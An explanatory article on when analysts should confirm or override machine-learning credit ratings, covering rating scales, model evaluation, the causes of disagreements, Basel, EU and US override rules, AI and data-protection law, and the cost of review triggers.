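# Human review of machine-learning credit ratings: when an analyst should override or confirm the model

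## Model rating, established rating and the analyst's decision

A credit rating is a grade that expresses how likely a borrower is to pay its debts. Moody's, S&P and Fitch, the three largest rating agencies, publish ratings of companies, banks and governments. Banks also grade the companies they lend to, and several euro-area central banks grade companies whose loans banks pledge as collateral. In many of these systems, a statistical model, increasingly a machine-learning one, produces a proposed grade called the model rating. If this differs from the established rating, which is the grade the borrower already holds, someone has to decide which one the lender will use. The grade recorded after that decision is the final rating. An analyst confirms the model rating by letting it stand, or overrides it by judging it wrong and recording another grade.

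### The scale and its most important line

Agencies write grades as letters, with a plus or minus for finer steps, and lenders often convert them to numbers. *Bounds for rating override rates* (Tasche, 2012) describes the common 17-grade version, from 17 for AAA down to 1 for CCC. Each step is a notch, so a move from BBB (9) to BBB- (8) is a one-notch downgrade. Moody's uses different symbols for the same steps, such as Baa3 for BBB-.

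Behind the grade stands a probability of default (PD), the estimated chance that the borrower defaults within a set period, usually one year. The agencies draw a line between grades 8 and 7. Borrowers above it are investment grade and those below it speculative grade, and the long-run default rates that Tasche quotes from the two largest agencies lie far apart:

| | Grades | Moody's, yearly defaults 1983–2010 | S&P, yearly defaults 1981–2010 |
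|---|---|---|---|
| Investment grade | 17 (AAA) to 8 (BBB-) | 0.095% | 0.13% |
| Speculative grade | 7 (BB+) and below | 4.944% | 4.36% |

The amount of risk in a notch varies along the rating scale. *The Bank of Italy's statistical model for the credit assessment* (Narizzano, Orlandi and Scalia, 2024) lists the 18 classes into which the Bank sorts companies by probability of default (PD). One class near the top covers PDs from 0.03 to 0.05 per cent, and one near the bottom covers 5 to 25 per cent. Two notches among the best borrowers can therefore mean a difference of a few hundredths of a percentage point. The consequences of a disagreement over a rating depend more on whether it crosses a threshold that someone uses to make decisions than on the number of notches. *The use of Banca d'Italia's credit assessment system for Italian non-financial firms* (Di Virgilio, Iannamorelli and colleagues,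 2025) explains that under the euro area's ordinary collateral rules, a bank loan qualifies only if the borrower's PD is at most 0.40 per cent. Companies at 0.39 and 0.41 per cent therefore get different treatment, although no model can reliably tell them apart.

### Three steps from data to final rating

Tasche breaks a rating action into three steps. First, a model computes a score from data about the borrower, typically balance-sheet ratios and sometimes an officer's marks for qualities such as management. Next, a look-up table turns the score into a grade, g\*. Last, a credit expert or a committee reviews g\* and either accepts it or assigns another grade, g. Whenever g differs from g\*, the experts must record both grades and their reasons. Many lenders also limit how far and in which direction an override may go.

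The Bank of Italy runs a process of this kind. Every month its model estimates one-year PDs for about 370,000 companies without human involvement. Analysts then assess about 4,000 of them a year, chiefly companies whose loans make up much of the collateral. The first analyst starts from the model's PD and its components, then marks whether each of a set of risk profiles, including financial flexibility, management and industry, improves, confirms or worsens the model's assessment. A second analyst also takes part, and some cases go on to a rating committee.

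The second step is easy to overlook. If the look-up table is badly set, every borrower is rated a notch too high or too low, however good the scores are. An analyst can correct these ratings one by one, but Tasche counts such overrides as avoidable because recalibrating the model would remove the need for them.

### What the model was trained to predict

Developers build a machine-learning model from past cases, each with inputs (debt, profits, growth and so on) and a label, the answer the model should give. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights until its outputs come close to the labels, and the developers then test the model on cases they held back. Some developers use the grades that agencies gave as labels, while others use whether the borrower later defaulted. This choice determines what a disagreement between the model and the established rating can mean.

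*Modelling Sovereign Credit Ratings* (Overes and van der Wel, 2021) tests how well models can predict Moody's ratings on a 17-grade scale. The data cover 62 countries from 2001 to 2019, with 1,178 observations in all. The models use nine inputs from one year, such as government debt, GDP per capita and an index of regulatory quality, to predict the rating on 1 January of the next. The best model, a small neural network, gives each grade a probability and selects the most likely. It matched Moody's rating exactly in 68 per cent of cases and was within one notch in 86 per cent. Ordered logit, the standard statistical method for ranked categories, matched exactly in 33 per cent and was within one notch in 57 per cent. When the neural network's grade differed from Moody's, it was higher about as often as it was lower.

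These figures probably overstate the network's accuracy. Each country-year was treated as a separate case, and the cases were split at random into ten parts, with nine used for training and the tenth for testing. Germany in 2010 could therefore be a test case while Germany in 2009 and 2011 were in the training data. Government ratings change slowly, and most countries with the top grade kept it for the whole period, so a network can do well on this test partly by recognising the country. Accuracy was nearly the same when whole years were held out, but the training data still included the same countries in neighbouring years. Holding out whole countries would be a harder test, and a fairer one of how the model rates borrowers that are not in its training data.

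Even if the 68 per cent agreement rate is accurate, a reviewer of 1,000 such ratings would find about 320 disagreements, about 140 of them larger than one notch.

Corporate models of this kind often work with coarser grades. In *CreditARF*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2025) assembled 2,307 samples with 19 financial figures each, added the text of the companies' annual reports, and predicted one of seven classes from AAA to CCC. They report that the text raised accuracy by 8 to 12 per cent. Without pluses and minuses, however, a miss by one class can mean anything from one notch (BBB- against BB+) to five (BBB+ against BB-), so accuracy on seven classes is a poor guide to accuracy in notches. Using text does not require a large language model. In *Forecasting Credit Ratings*, Drinkall, Pierrehumbert and Zohren (2024) got better forecasts from XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees,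 than from the generative language models of that time, when they gave XGBoost company accounts, economic data and a numerical encoding of the text.

For all these models, "accuracy" means agreement with the agency, so any disagreement counts as an error. A disagreement can show the analyst that the agency graded this borrower differently from how it usually grades borrowers with similar figures. There may be an excellent reason for the difference, and it is still worth asking for that reason, but the disagreement is not separate evidence about whether the borrower will pay.

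A model trained on defaults estimates risk independently of agency ratings. The Bank of Italy's model, for example, is a logistic regression (a standard formula that turns weighted inputs into a probability) with some inputs reshaped by decision trees. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency rates a company BBB- (8), the model gives it a probability of default (PD) of 2 per cent, and the lender's table places 2 per cent at BB (6). The two-notch gap may reflect a real difference in how the agency and the model assess risk, and either assessment could be right. The coming year is unlikely to show which is right, because 49 out of 50 companies with a PD of 2 per cent survive the year.

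The drawback of default labels is that defaults are rare. At the Moody's rate in the table above, a lender with 500 investment-grade borrowers would wait about two years for a single default, which is one reason people who rate governments and large companies train on grades instead. Rarity also makes plain accuracy useless. In the data behind *Evolutionary Rule Extraction from Corporate Default Prediction Models* (2026), 1.4 per cent of companies defaulted, so a model that called every company safe would be right 98.6 per cent of the time. The paper uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of defaulters flagged and the share of survivors cleared, on which the same model would score 0.5. XGBoost reached 0.901 and logistic regression only 0.551. Part of that gap may come from where the cut-off between "safe" and "risky" was set, which affects balanced accuracy. Narizzano and colleagues,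 summing up earlier comparisons, describe the average advantage of machine learning as slight. At the same central bank, Columba, Cugliari and Di Virgilio (2026), in *Credit Risk Assessment with Stacked Machine Learning*, found that machine-learning models separated defaulters from survivors better than the bank's own model, but they held back from replacing it because the new models are hard to interpret.

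Some models fit neither group. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Credit Spreads and Ratings with Machine Learning*, used 167 indicators and 11,317 Chinese bonds issued between 2012 and 2023. They ranked the bonds by credit spread, the extra yield investors demand for bearing risk, and divided the ranking into ten classes labelled from AAA to C. Their two models predicted the next month's class correctly in 81 and 83 per cent of cases. Although the labels look like agency ratings, the classes reflect the bond market's opinion, so when such a model's class differs from an agency's rating, it is the market that disagrees with the agency.

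### Accuracy ratio

The usual yardstick for a rating system judged against defaults is the accuracy ratio. Pick at random one borrower that went on to default and one that survived. The accuracy ratio is the probability that the defaulter had the worse grade, minus the probability that it had the better one:

AR = P(defaulter graded worse) − P(defaulter graded better)

In a hypothetical sample of 100 such pairs, if the defaulter has the worse grade in 80, the better grade in 10 and the same grade in 10, the accuracy ratio is 0.70. Random grades give 0 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Many papers instead report AUROC, which carries the same information but is 0.5 for random grades. The accuracy ratio is twice the AUROC, minus one. *The Expert Assessment within Banca d'Italia's In-House Credit Assessment System* (Esposito, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2026) reports that analysts' assessments raised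 AUROC by around 2 percentage points, which is equivalent to about 4 points of accuracy ratio.

The accuracy ratio measures only ranking. Lowering every rating by one notch would leave it unchanged, as long as no two grades merged at the bottom of the scale. A model with an excellent accuracy ratio can therefore disagree with every established rating in the portfolio.

### Why the established rating is not the right answer

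Tasche thinks agency ratings of companies are good in general, but he does not treat them as the truth against which a model's rating should be judged. Agencies rating the same borrower often agree but sometimes differ, occasionally by a lot, so they cannot all be right. Lenders' own ratings vary too. Central Banking's *Italian lenders do not under-report default risks* describes research that found Italian banks' internal ratings of companies largely similar to the central bank's but less conservative. A model could disagree with one bank's rating of a borrower and agree with another's.

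An established rating can also be weeks or months out of date. Wu and colleagues follow two bonds of Vanke, a Chinese property developer, whose credit spreads indicated a sharp rise in risk by early October 2023. Their model predicted the rise at the end of September. Fitch and Moody's did not cut their ratings from the equivalent of BBB+ to BBB- until 17 October and 24 November respectively, S&P stayed at BBB+ all year, and nine Chinese agencies kept AAA. (Chinese agencies grade on a domestic scale, so their ratings look further out of line than they were.) This is one case from a paper that argues for the model, and it does not show how often the model raised false alarms.

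Some gaps come from the purpose of the rating. Agencies generally aim to rate through the business cycle, which means they try to look past a recession that they expect the borrower to survive. There is no reason for a model that predicts default within a year to do this. The Bank of Italy's PDs rose slightly at the end of 2023, and Di Virgilio and colleagues attribute the whole rise to the state of the economy, since the parts of the model that use companies' accounts and payment records were stable. An analyst looking for a change at a particular company might well have found none. Gaps can also come from older data in the model. Its PDs for the end of 2024 used payment data from that year but accounts mostly from 2023, so a recent agency review may well be more up to date.

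### Four explanations of a disagreement

When the model's rating differs from the established rating by, say, three notches, the reviewer has to work out which of four causes explains the gap. Overes and van der Wel's neural network can illustrate all four.

- The inputs are wrong. The paper lists each country's current account balance, its net income from trade and investment abroad, as a percentage of GDP. Yet the top one per cent of values lie above 236, and no country earns a surplus of more than twice its output. The numbers look like billions of dollars. This input was the third most influential in the network, by SHAP values, which divide a prediction among its inputs. Anyone who later fed the network true percentages would get a distorted rating. The remedy is an input correction: fix the data and run the model again before judging its output.
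- The model lacks information. The authors left out whether a country had defaulted before, because their sample held too few defaults to train on. Two governments with the same nine figures get the same model rating even if one of them defaulted five years ago. Esposito, Guglielmi and colleagues (2026), in *The Expert Assessment*, see this as the main use of analysts, who can add forward-looking and qualitative factors that statistical models may miss, at the price of more subjectivity. If the missing fact is important enough, the analyst overrides.
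- The established rating is out of date. Suppose a government's debt jumped during the year and Moody's had not acted by 1 January. The network, working from the new figures, would propose a lower grade and count as wrong in the authors' test, though it might simply be early. Here the analyst should confirm the model rating.
- The model is in error. The data are right, nothing relevant is missing, and the output still makes no sense. Inflation had almost no influence on the network's ratings, although the authors themselves regard hyperinflation as an obviously bad sign that should lead to a low rating. A government whose other figures held up while prices ran out of control could keep a good model rating. That calls for an override, and for a report to the people who maintain the model, because the next such case will go wrong in the same way.

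An analyst cannot tell what caused a gap between the model rating and the established rating from its size, and a single gap can have several causes. If the two ratings differ by three notches, correcting a misreported debt figure might remove two of them, while the third remains because nobody has reviewed the established rating for a year.

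## What banking rules and AI law require of overrides

Most duties on overriding the ratings of companies and governments come from banking law, because these ratings can affect how much capital a bank needs. Capital is the shareholders' money that a bank must have available to absorb losses on its loans. Under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, a bank with its supervisor's permission calculates its required capital from its own ratings. An analyst who raises a borrower's rating by two notches therefore also reduces the capital the bank needs, so supervisors want to know who changed the rating, why, and how the borrower fared afterwards. In June 2024, internal models covered about 60 per cent of the risk-weighted credit exposures of the largest euro-area banks, which the European Central Bank supervises (ECB, 2025).

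These rules apply to IRB banks, but not to Moody's or to the Bank of Italy when it grades companies whose loans serve as collateral. AI and data-protection law mostly protects individuals, so it affects company lending mainly when a person is liable for the loan.

### The Basel standard

The Basel Committee, a body of central banks and bank supervisors, writes the international standard for bank capital, which has no legal force until a country adopts it. Some countries copy it closely. For example, paragraph *CA-5.8.39* of Bahrain's rulebook repeats the Committee's paragraph on overrides almost word for word.

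The Basel Committee's current text is *IRB approach*, chapter CRE36 of its framework. Paragraphs 36.33 and 36.44, numbered 417 and 428 in the 2006 version, matter most for overrides.

Paragraph 36.33 allows a bank to base its ratings mainly on a model, on the condition that people consider the relevant information outside it. The Committee's reasoning is that a model avoids some of the erratic mistakes of human raters but makes mistakes of its own, because it uses only part of what the bank knows. The bank must therefore:

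- check that the data entering the model are accurate, complete and appropriate;
- write down how its staff are to combine the model's result with their own judgement;
- have people review model ratings, with a focus on errors that come from the model's known weaknesses;
- keep trying to improve the model.

A bank must also document any circumstances in which its model does not work well, and reviewers can use this list to decide where to look. Overes and van der Wel's neural network, for example, gave inflation almost no weight when rating governments. A bank using it would have to record that weakness and have someone check the ratings of countries with very high inflation.

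Paragraph 36.44 requires the bank to monitor cases in which a person overrode the model's rating, excluded a variable or altered an input. The bank must name the staff who approve overrides, identify each override and track the performance of overridden ratings separately from the rest. The words "inputs were altered" are broad enough to include corrections, such as removing an extra zero from a debt figure. Correcting an error is different from disagreeing with the model, and a bank that logs both under one heading will later be unable to tell how often its analysts disagreed.

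The chapter also requires someone who does not directly benefit from the loan to complete or approve the rating, so a loan officer whose bonus depends on new lending cannot give final approval to an upgrade. The bank must keep each borrower's rating history, including the date of each rating, the method and key data used, and the person or model responsible.

An agency's grade may be the main factor in a bank's rating, but the bank must still consider other relevant information. A Moody's grade of Baa3 is therefore a weak reason for an override if the analyst has looked at nothing else. The bank must also refresh its own ratings at least once a year, and sooner when important news arrives. If the established rating is the bank's own and 18 months old, the bank has missed the annual deadline, regardless of the model's rating.

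The Committee expects banks to look further ahead than one year when they assign ratings, although the PD attached to each grade covers one year. An analyst may therefore have good grounds to override a one-year model if the borrower has a large bond due in three years. The Committee does not set a maximum number of notches for an override, a maximum share of overridden ratings or a measure of whether overrides perform well, so each country or bank has to set its own.

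### EU law and the 2017 guidelines

In the European Union, Article 172(3) of the Capital Requirements Regulation makes the Basel paragraph directly binding law. A bank must document the situations in which staff may override the inputs or outputs of the rating process, record each override and the person responsible, and analyse how borrowers whose ratings were overridden performed, both overall and for each responsible person.

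The requirement to assess each person is stricter than Basel's and hard to meet with default data. If an analyst overrides 40 ratings a year and the borrowers have an average probability of default of 2 per cent, then on average fewer than one of them will default within the year. That is far too few to tell whether the analyst's results reflect skill or luck.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common rules for EU banks and supervisors, sets out the detail in its *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and the treatment of defaulted exposures* (2017). The guidelines have applied since January 2021. They have less legal force than the Regulation, but banks must make "every effort" to comply, and a national supervisor that does not intend to comply must give its reasons.

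Section 8.2 allows human judgement at three points. First, an officer may score the quality of a company's management, if the model takes such a score as an input. Second, an analyst may override an input. For example, if the company sold a division in November, the analyst may replace last year's reported profit with the profit of the remaining business. Third, the analyst may leave the inputs unchanged and override the output, for example by lowering the grade from BBB- to BB+. The EBA wants banks to have policies for overriding inputs as well as outputs. Without a policy on inputs, an analyst who could not get approval for a better grade could reach it by adjusting the profit figure.

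Banks must limit overrides that reduce the estimated risk but should not limit those that increase it. The EBA lets each bank decide the size of the limit. For example, a bank might let analysts lower a rating as far as they like but raise it by only one notch. If the model proposes BB (6) and the analyst believes BBB- (8) is right, the final rating can be no better than BB+ (7), which is still speculative grade.

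The asymmetry makes sense as protection for the bank's capital, because the bank gains from overly generous upgrades. But it does not improve accuracy when the model is too harsh. The borrower in this example may pay a higher interest rate because the analyst found an error but is allowed to correct only half of it.

For each override, the bank must record its size, reason and date, and who made and approved it. Analysts should choose the reason from a fixed list where possible, because fixed reasons are easy to count. If "recent merger" accounts for a third of all overrides, for example, the developers know what the model is missing.

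The bank must also set a maximum override rate for each model and act when analysts exceed it. It has to monitor the rate in each calibration segment, a group of borrowers whose PDs it calibrates together. An invented portfolio shows why this matters:

| Segment | Companies | Overrides | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General companies | 900 | 63 | 7% |
| Shipping companies | 100 | 37 | 37% |
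| All companies | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

A bank might see no problem in an overall override rate of 10 per cent even when its model is failing for shipping companies. When there are many overrides, the EBA expects the bank to improve the model. That would remove the overrides that Tasche calls avoidable.

A maximum override rate may also lead analysts to confirm ratings they believe are wrong if they are close to the limit late in the year. A bank can reduce that risk by treating a breach as a reason to examine the model and letting analysts continue to make justified overrides in the meantime.

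**Performance before and after.** The bank must follow the borrowers whose ratings its staff overrode, and regularly compare the model's performance before and after overrides of its output. If overrides significantly reduced predictive power, the bank has to correct how its staff use them. The EBA defines predictive power here as the ability to quantify risk accurately. An accuracy ratio alone cannot show that, because it would miss a set of overrides that left every PD too low. (The methods for this comparison come under "Testing whether overrides improve ratings".)

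Overrides also affect the PD that a bank attaches to a grade. Suppose a model places 1,000 companies in grade BB, and analysts then move 100 of them down to B. Over the next year, 20 of the 1,000 companies default, including 8 of those moved to B. The default rate is 2 per cent for the model's original BB group, but 1.3 per cent for the 900 companies left in BB. A bank that gave those 900 a PD of 2 per cent would be using the rate for a different group of companies. In a published answer to a bank's question, the EBA confirmed that banks must take overrides into account when they calibrate PDs to long-run default rates. Banks must also consider the effect of a change in override policy. If the bank in this example banned downgrades, the default rate in BB would rise to 2 per cent, even though neither the model nor the companies had changed.

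When a borrower's accounts are missing or its rating is out of date, the bank must use a more conservative risk estimate, rather than an override, until it has fixed the problem. An analyst who has no recent accounts therefore cannot simply confirm the model rating.

### What the ECB expects of machine-learning models

The ECB's guide to internal models explains how the ECB interprets the EU rules when it inspects a bank. The July 2025 revision added a section on machine learning. In announcing the revision, the ECB said its aims were that models using these techniques should be adequately explainable and that their performance should justify their complexity.

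Explainability matters for overrides because Basel and EU rules expect reviewers to add information the model leaves out, and reviewers can do that only if they know what the model has already used. For example, if an analyst lowers a rating because a company has lost its largest customer, but the model's rating already reflects the loss through falling sales, the final rating counts the loss twice.

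Published comparisons disagree on how much machine learning improves on logistic regression, so whether the improvement justifies a more complex model depends on which comparison a bank chooses. A bank therefore has good reason to test both kinds of model on its own borrowers.

Under the ECB's 2018 guide, as summarised in the Open Risk Manual's *Human Judgement*, banks had to complement a statistical model with judgement, but they should rely more on the model when they had more relevant observations. A bank with few observations could use more judgement, but it had to add a larger safety margin to its risk estimates and could not base them on judgement alone. Governments and large companies rarely default, so this principle leaves analysts the most room for judgement on those borrowers, but the larger margin raises the estimated probability of default.

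### Changing the override rules

A European bank that wants to change its override policy has to involve its supervisor. Under the 2014 rules, banks needed permission in advance to change their method for overriding inputs or outputs. Supervisors received so many requests for model changes of all kinds that banks waited a long time to make improvements, and supervisors had less time for their own investigations.

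The EBA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026) would, in most cases, require banks to notify their supervisor of a change instead of asking permission. A bank would give notice of a change to its override rules at least two months before applying it, and explain the reason and the expected effect. During those two months, the supervisor could object that the bank had misclassified the change and needed permission.

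Permission would still be necessary if the change reduced risk-weighted exposures (loans and other claims, each weighted by its risk) by either of these amounts:

- 1.5 per cent or more of the whole banking group's total for credit risk;
- 15 per cent or more of the total that the rating system covers.

If a bank had €200 billion of risk-weighted credit exposures, with €12 billion of them under its corporate rating system, the limits would be €3 billion and €1.8 billion. Suppose the bank let analysts raise ratings by three notches instead of one. If this cut risk-weighted exposures by €2 billion, it would exceed the €1.8 billion limit and the bank would need permission. If the cut were €1 billion, two months' notice would be enough. Only reductions count towards these limits, so a stricter policy that increased risk-weighted exposures would need notice but not permission, however large the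 increase.

A bank would need permission for some changes to the model itself, whatever their effect on capital. These include switching from a simple regression to a more complex model, such as a random forest or neural network, and switching from training on agency grades to training on the bank's own defaults. The bank would also need permission to change the link between the model's inputs and its ratings if this fundamentally altered how far the model relies on human judgement.

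The EBA published this final draft on 30 March 2026 and sent it to the European Commission for adoption. In June 2026 the EBA listed the standards as not yet applicable. Until they take effect, banks must follow the older procedure.

### United States: from SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

For 15 years, the main American guidance on overrides was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks, issued in 2011. They treated an override as a sign that the model was not working as intended or had limitations, and asked banks to examine the reasons for overrides and track the results. A high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved performance, was "often a sign that the underlying model needs revision or redevelopment."

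The agencies concluded that if analysts' changes keep making ratings better, the analysts know something the model could learn. Analysts and managers can easily overlook this, and managers may conclude only that the review process is working.

On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text never uses the word "override". It refers to "overlays" and adjustments, which a bank may need when a model no longer performs as expected. An overlay usually corrects a model's results for a whole group of borrowers, for example by raising every hotel company's PD during a pandemic, whereas an override changes one borrower's rating.

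Some of the new principles still bear on overrides. The agencies recommend comparing a model's results with actual outcomes, and note that this also helps to evaluate expert judgement when the model's design relies heavily on it. They also keep the idea of "effective challenge", which is criticism of a model by people with enough expertise, independence and standing to get it changed. A bank could reasonably base override tracking on these principles, but the agencies do not make that connection themselves.

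The new guidance is also milder. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they say that failure to follow it will not by itself bring supervisory criticism. They can still act if poor model management leads a bank to break the law or engage in unsafe or unsound practices. An American bank that stopped tracking overrides would therefore not breach SR 26-2, but it might struggle to defend itself if bad overrides later caused large losses.

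SR 26-2 covers machine-learning models that score or rate borrowers, such as XGBoost. It excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with limited supervision. The agencies still expect a bank's general risk management to cover both. The OCC's accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models and announced a planned request for information on how banks use AI.

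Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026) describes how a tool can come to influence a bank's ratings without being listed as a model. The bank buys the tool to enter companies' accounts into its systems. The tool then begins to flag problems and draft credit memos, and eventually the bank's ratings move with its output. Such a bank cannot track overrides because it has no recorded model rating to compare with the final one. The article's basic questions for lenders include whether a person can override a tool and whether the bank tracks those overrides.

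In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, apply to business credit as well as consumer credit. When a lender has to state its reasons for refusing a loan, it must give the specific principal reasons, even if it used a complex model. If the refusal followed an analyst's downgrade, a list of the model's most influential inputs might leave out the real reason. The analyst's written explanation, already kept for the supervisor, can then help the lender state that reason.

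### AI and data-protection law

The EU's AI Act contains the most explicit legal duty of human oversight. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. The lender using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The section "Why reviewers miss model errors and add their own" covers whether people given these powers catch errors.

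For credit, however, the Act's list of high-risk systems covers only those that evaluate the creditworthiness of individuals, so Article 14 does not require anyone to review a model's ratings of companies or governments. Lawmakers also stated in the Act's recitals that systems which EU law provides for calculating banks' capital should not count as high-risk. How far that exception applies to models that rate individuals is debatable, because the Basel Committee requires IRB banks to use their ratings in approving loans as well as in calculating capital.

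The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the category that includes credit scoring. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, the National Law Review reported in July 2026.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the person can then usually demand human intervention and contest the result.

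In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. In the case before it, a lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, scored her. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused applicants with low scores in almost every instance. The Court also reasoned that accepting SCHUFA's argument would leave a gap in protection, because the lender could not explain the score and the bureau, which could, would owe the applicant nothing under Article 22.

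Under the judgment, an employee's formal sign-off is a poor defence for a lender whose staff almost always follow the score, because the score is still the decision. But the GDPR protects only natural persons, so a company cannot use the judgment to demand human review of its own rating.

The EU duties therefore depend on who receives the rating or score:

| Who the model rates | Capital rules on overrides, at an IRB bank | AI Act, Article 14, from December 2027 | GDPR, Article 22 |
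|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Yes | No | No |
| Company | Yes | No | No |
| Sole trader | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the score in effect decides |
| Owner who guarantees a company's loan | Yes, if the guarantee reduces the bank's capital requirement | Yes, for a model that scores the owner | Yes, if the score in effect decides |

Colorado law makes a similar distinction between individuals and companies. According to Legal 500, a law in force from January 2027 gives individuals rights to explanation, correction and human review when automated systems shape important decisions about them, including lending decisions. The law does not treat a company's loan as a consumer matter, but it may apply when the lender also assesses an owner or guarantor. A bank that lends to a family business on the founder's personal guarantee may therefore have to offer human review of the founder's score but not of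 the business's rating.

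## Choosing which disagreements go to an analyst

Basel and EU rules require people to review model ratings, but leave each bank to decide which ratings an analyst should review. The bank defines these cases with an escalation trigger, a written condition that sends a case to an analyst. The simplest trigger is a gap of a set number of notches between the model rating and the established rating.

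### What a notch trigger costs

Suppose an invented lender has 1,000 ratings and its analysts spend four hours on each review:

| Gap between model and established rating | Ratings | Hours to review all of them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 520 | 2,080 |
| One notch | 330 | 1,320 |
| Two notches | 100 | 400 |
| Three notches | 35 | 140 |
| Four notches or more | 15 | 60 |

If analysts review only disagreements of three or more notches, they have 50 cases, which take 200 hours. Lowering the trigger to two notches raises this to 150 cases and 600 hours. Reviewing every disagreement would mean 480 cases and 1,920 hours, or 48 forty-hour weeks. The share of cases with gaps of two or more notches, 15 per cent here, is realistic, since Overes and van der Wel's neural network missed Moody's rating by more than one notch in 14 per cent of cases.

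A notch trigger is easy to write down, and an auditor can check that the lender applied it. It also stops analysts from picking only the cases that interest them. But it treats all notches alike, even though some matter far more than others.

### Other reasons to send a case

Under capital rules for US life insurers, a one-notch difference can matter much more when it crosses the investment-grade line. A collateralised loan obligation (CLO) is a pool of company loans divided into slices, some of which bear losses before others. Mayer Brown's *The NAIC RBC Investment Risk And Analysis (E) Working Group* (2026) lists the new capital charges for these slices, which apply from the end of 2026. The charge is 3.245 per cent of a slice's value at BBB, 3.281 per cent at BBB- and 15.132 per cent at BB+, with a higher charge for some very thin slices. On a $10 million holding, a downgrade from BBB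 to BBB- adds $3,600 to the charge, while a further downgrade to BB+, which is below investment grade, adds almost $1.2 million.

The hypothetical lender could therefore keep its three-notch trigger and add every smaller gap that crosses the line. If there are 60 of these, analysts review 110 cases in 440 hours, which is 160 fewer hours than the two-notch trigger requires. They also review one-notch gaps that cross the line, which a two-notch trigger would miss.

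A lender can also compare probabilities of default (PDs) directly, using their ratio. A borrower in the Bank of Italy's 5 to 25 per cent class could go from a PD of 6 per cent to 24 per cent with no change of grade, but a trigger set at a threefold difference would catch this. The same trigger would catch a move from 0.01 to 0.04 per cent, which hardly matters, so the lender should also require a minimum difference in percentage points.

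In a recession, a one-year model raises most PDs at once while agency ratings change less, so hundreds of borrowers may pass the trigger in the same month. Dividing each borrower's ratio by the portfolio median would identify those whose position had worsened relative to the rest.

**Large exposure.** Like the Bank of Italy, a lender can concentrate on the borrowers that matter most to it. In the minutes published as NAIC's *Invested Assets (E) Task Force* (2026), auditors told US insurance regulators that they usually use an insurer's capital to decide how large an error must be to matter. They may set a lower threshold for accounts with significant risks, and they reconsider it when new information arrives. A bank could likewise set the review threshold at a gap of three notches for ordinary loans and one notch for any loan worth more than 1 per cent of its capital. It could review the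 ratings of its very largest loans even if there is no gap.

**Low confidence and unusual inputs.** *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) distinguishes between withholding a prediction for ambiguity, when a mistake is likely, and for novelty, when a case differs greatly from the training data. A case is ambiguous if a rating model gives BBB- a probability of 41 per cent and BB+ 39 per cent. An airline that sold almost no tickets last year is a novel case if the developers trained the model on ordinary years.

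A lender needs to check separately for borrowers unlike any in the model's training data, because the model can still give a very high probability to a grade for them. A basic check flags any input outside the range of, say, the middle 98 per cent of training cases, which also catches large typing errors. It misses strange combinations of ordinary values, such as a company with as much debt as a water utility and profits as unstable as a start-up's. To find those, the lender can measure how much a borrower differs from the most similar companies in the training data.

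### When review improves ratings

Sending more cases to analysts is worthwhile only if the corrections outweigh the new mistakes and the cost of the work. For any group of cases, let:

- *q* be the share of model ratings that are wrong, meaning that a thorough assessment would give a clearly different grade;
- *h* be the catch rate, the share of wrong ratings that reviewers correct;
- *f* be the false override rate, the share of right ratings that reviewers change for the worse;
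- *L* be the gain from correcting a wrong rating, and *M* the loss from spoiling a right one;
- *c* be the cost of a review.

Review pays if

q·h·L > (1 − q)·f·M + c

Suppose that reviewers correct 60 per cent of wrong ratings and wrongly change 15 per cent of correct ones, that *L* and *M* are equal, and that reviews cost nothing. These rates are invented; "Why reviewers miss model errors and add their own" covers measured performance. Review then does more good than harm only if more than 20 per cent of the ratings in the group are wrong.

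If 10 of the 50 ratings with gaps of three notches or more are wrong, and analysts correct 6 of them but wrongly change 6 of the 40 correct ones, the lender has as many wrong ratings after 200 hours of work as before. If 8 of the 100 two-notch cases are wrong, and analysts correct about 5 but wrongly change about 14 others, the lender ends up with about 9 more wrong ratings. The lender should judge each added group separately, because the combined result for all 150 cases would hide the difference between them.

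It is tempting to think that a large enough loan always justifies a review. But a large loan raises the cost of spoiling a right rating as well as the gain from mending a wrong one. Rearranging the condition gives the share of wrong ratings that a group needs:

q > (f·M + c) / (h·L + f·M)

If a review costs €400 and each change gains €4,000 when right and loses €4,000 when wrong, review is worthwhile only if more than 33 per cent of the model ratings are wrong. At €40,000 the threshold falls to 21 per cent. With these reviewers it never falls below 20 per cent, however large the loan, because higher stakes make the cost of the analyst's time unimportant but do not reduce the analyst's mistakes. The 60 small gaps across the investment-grade line therefore deserve review only if enough of those model ratings are wrong, however large the consequences.

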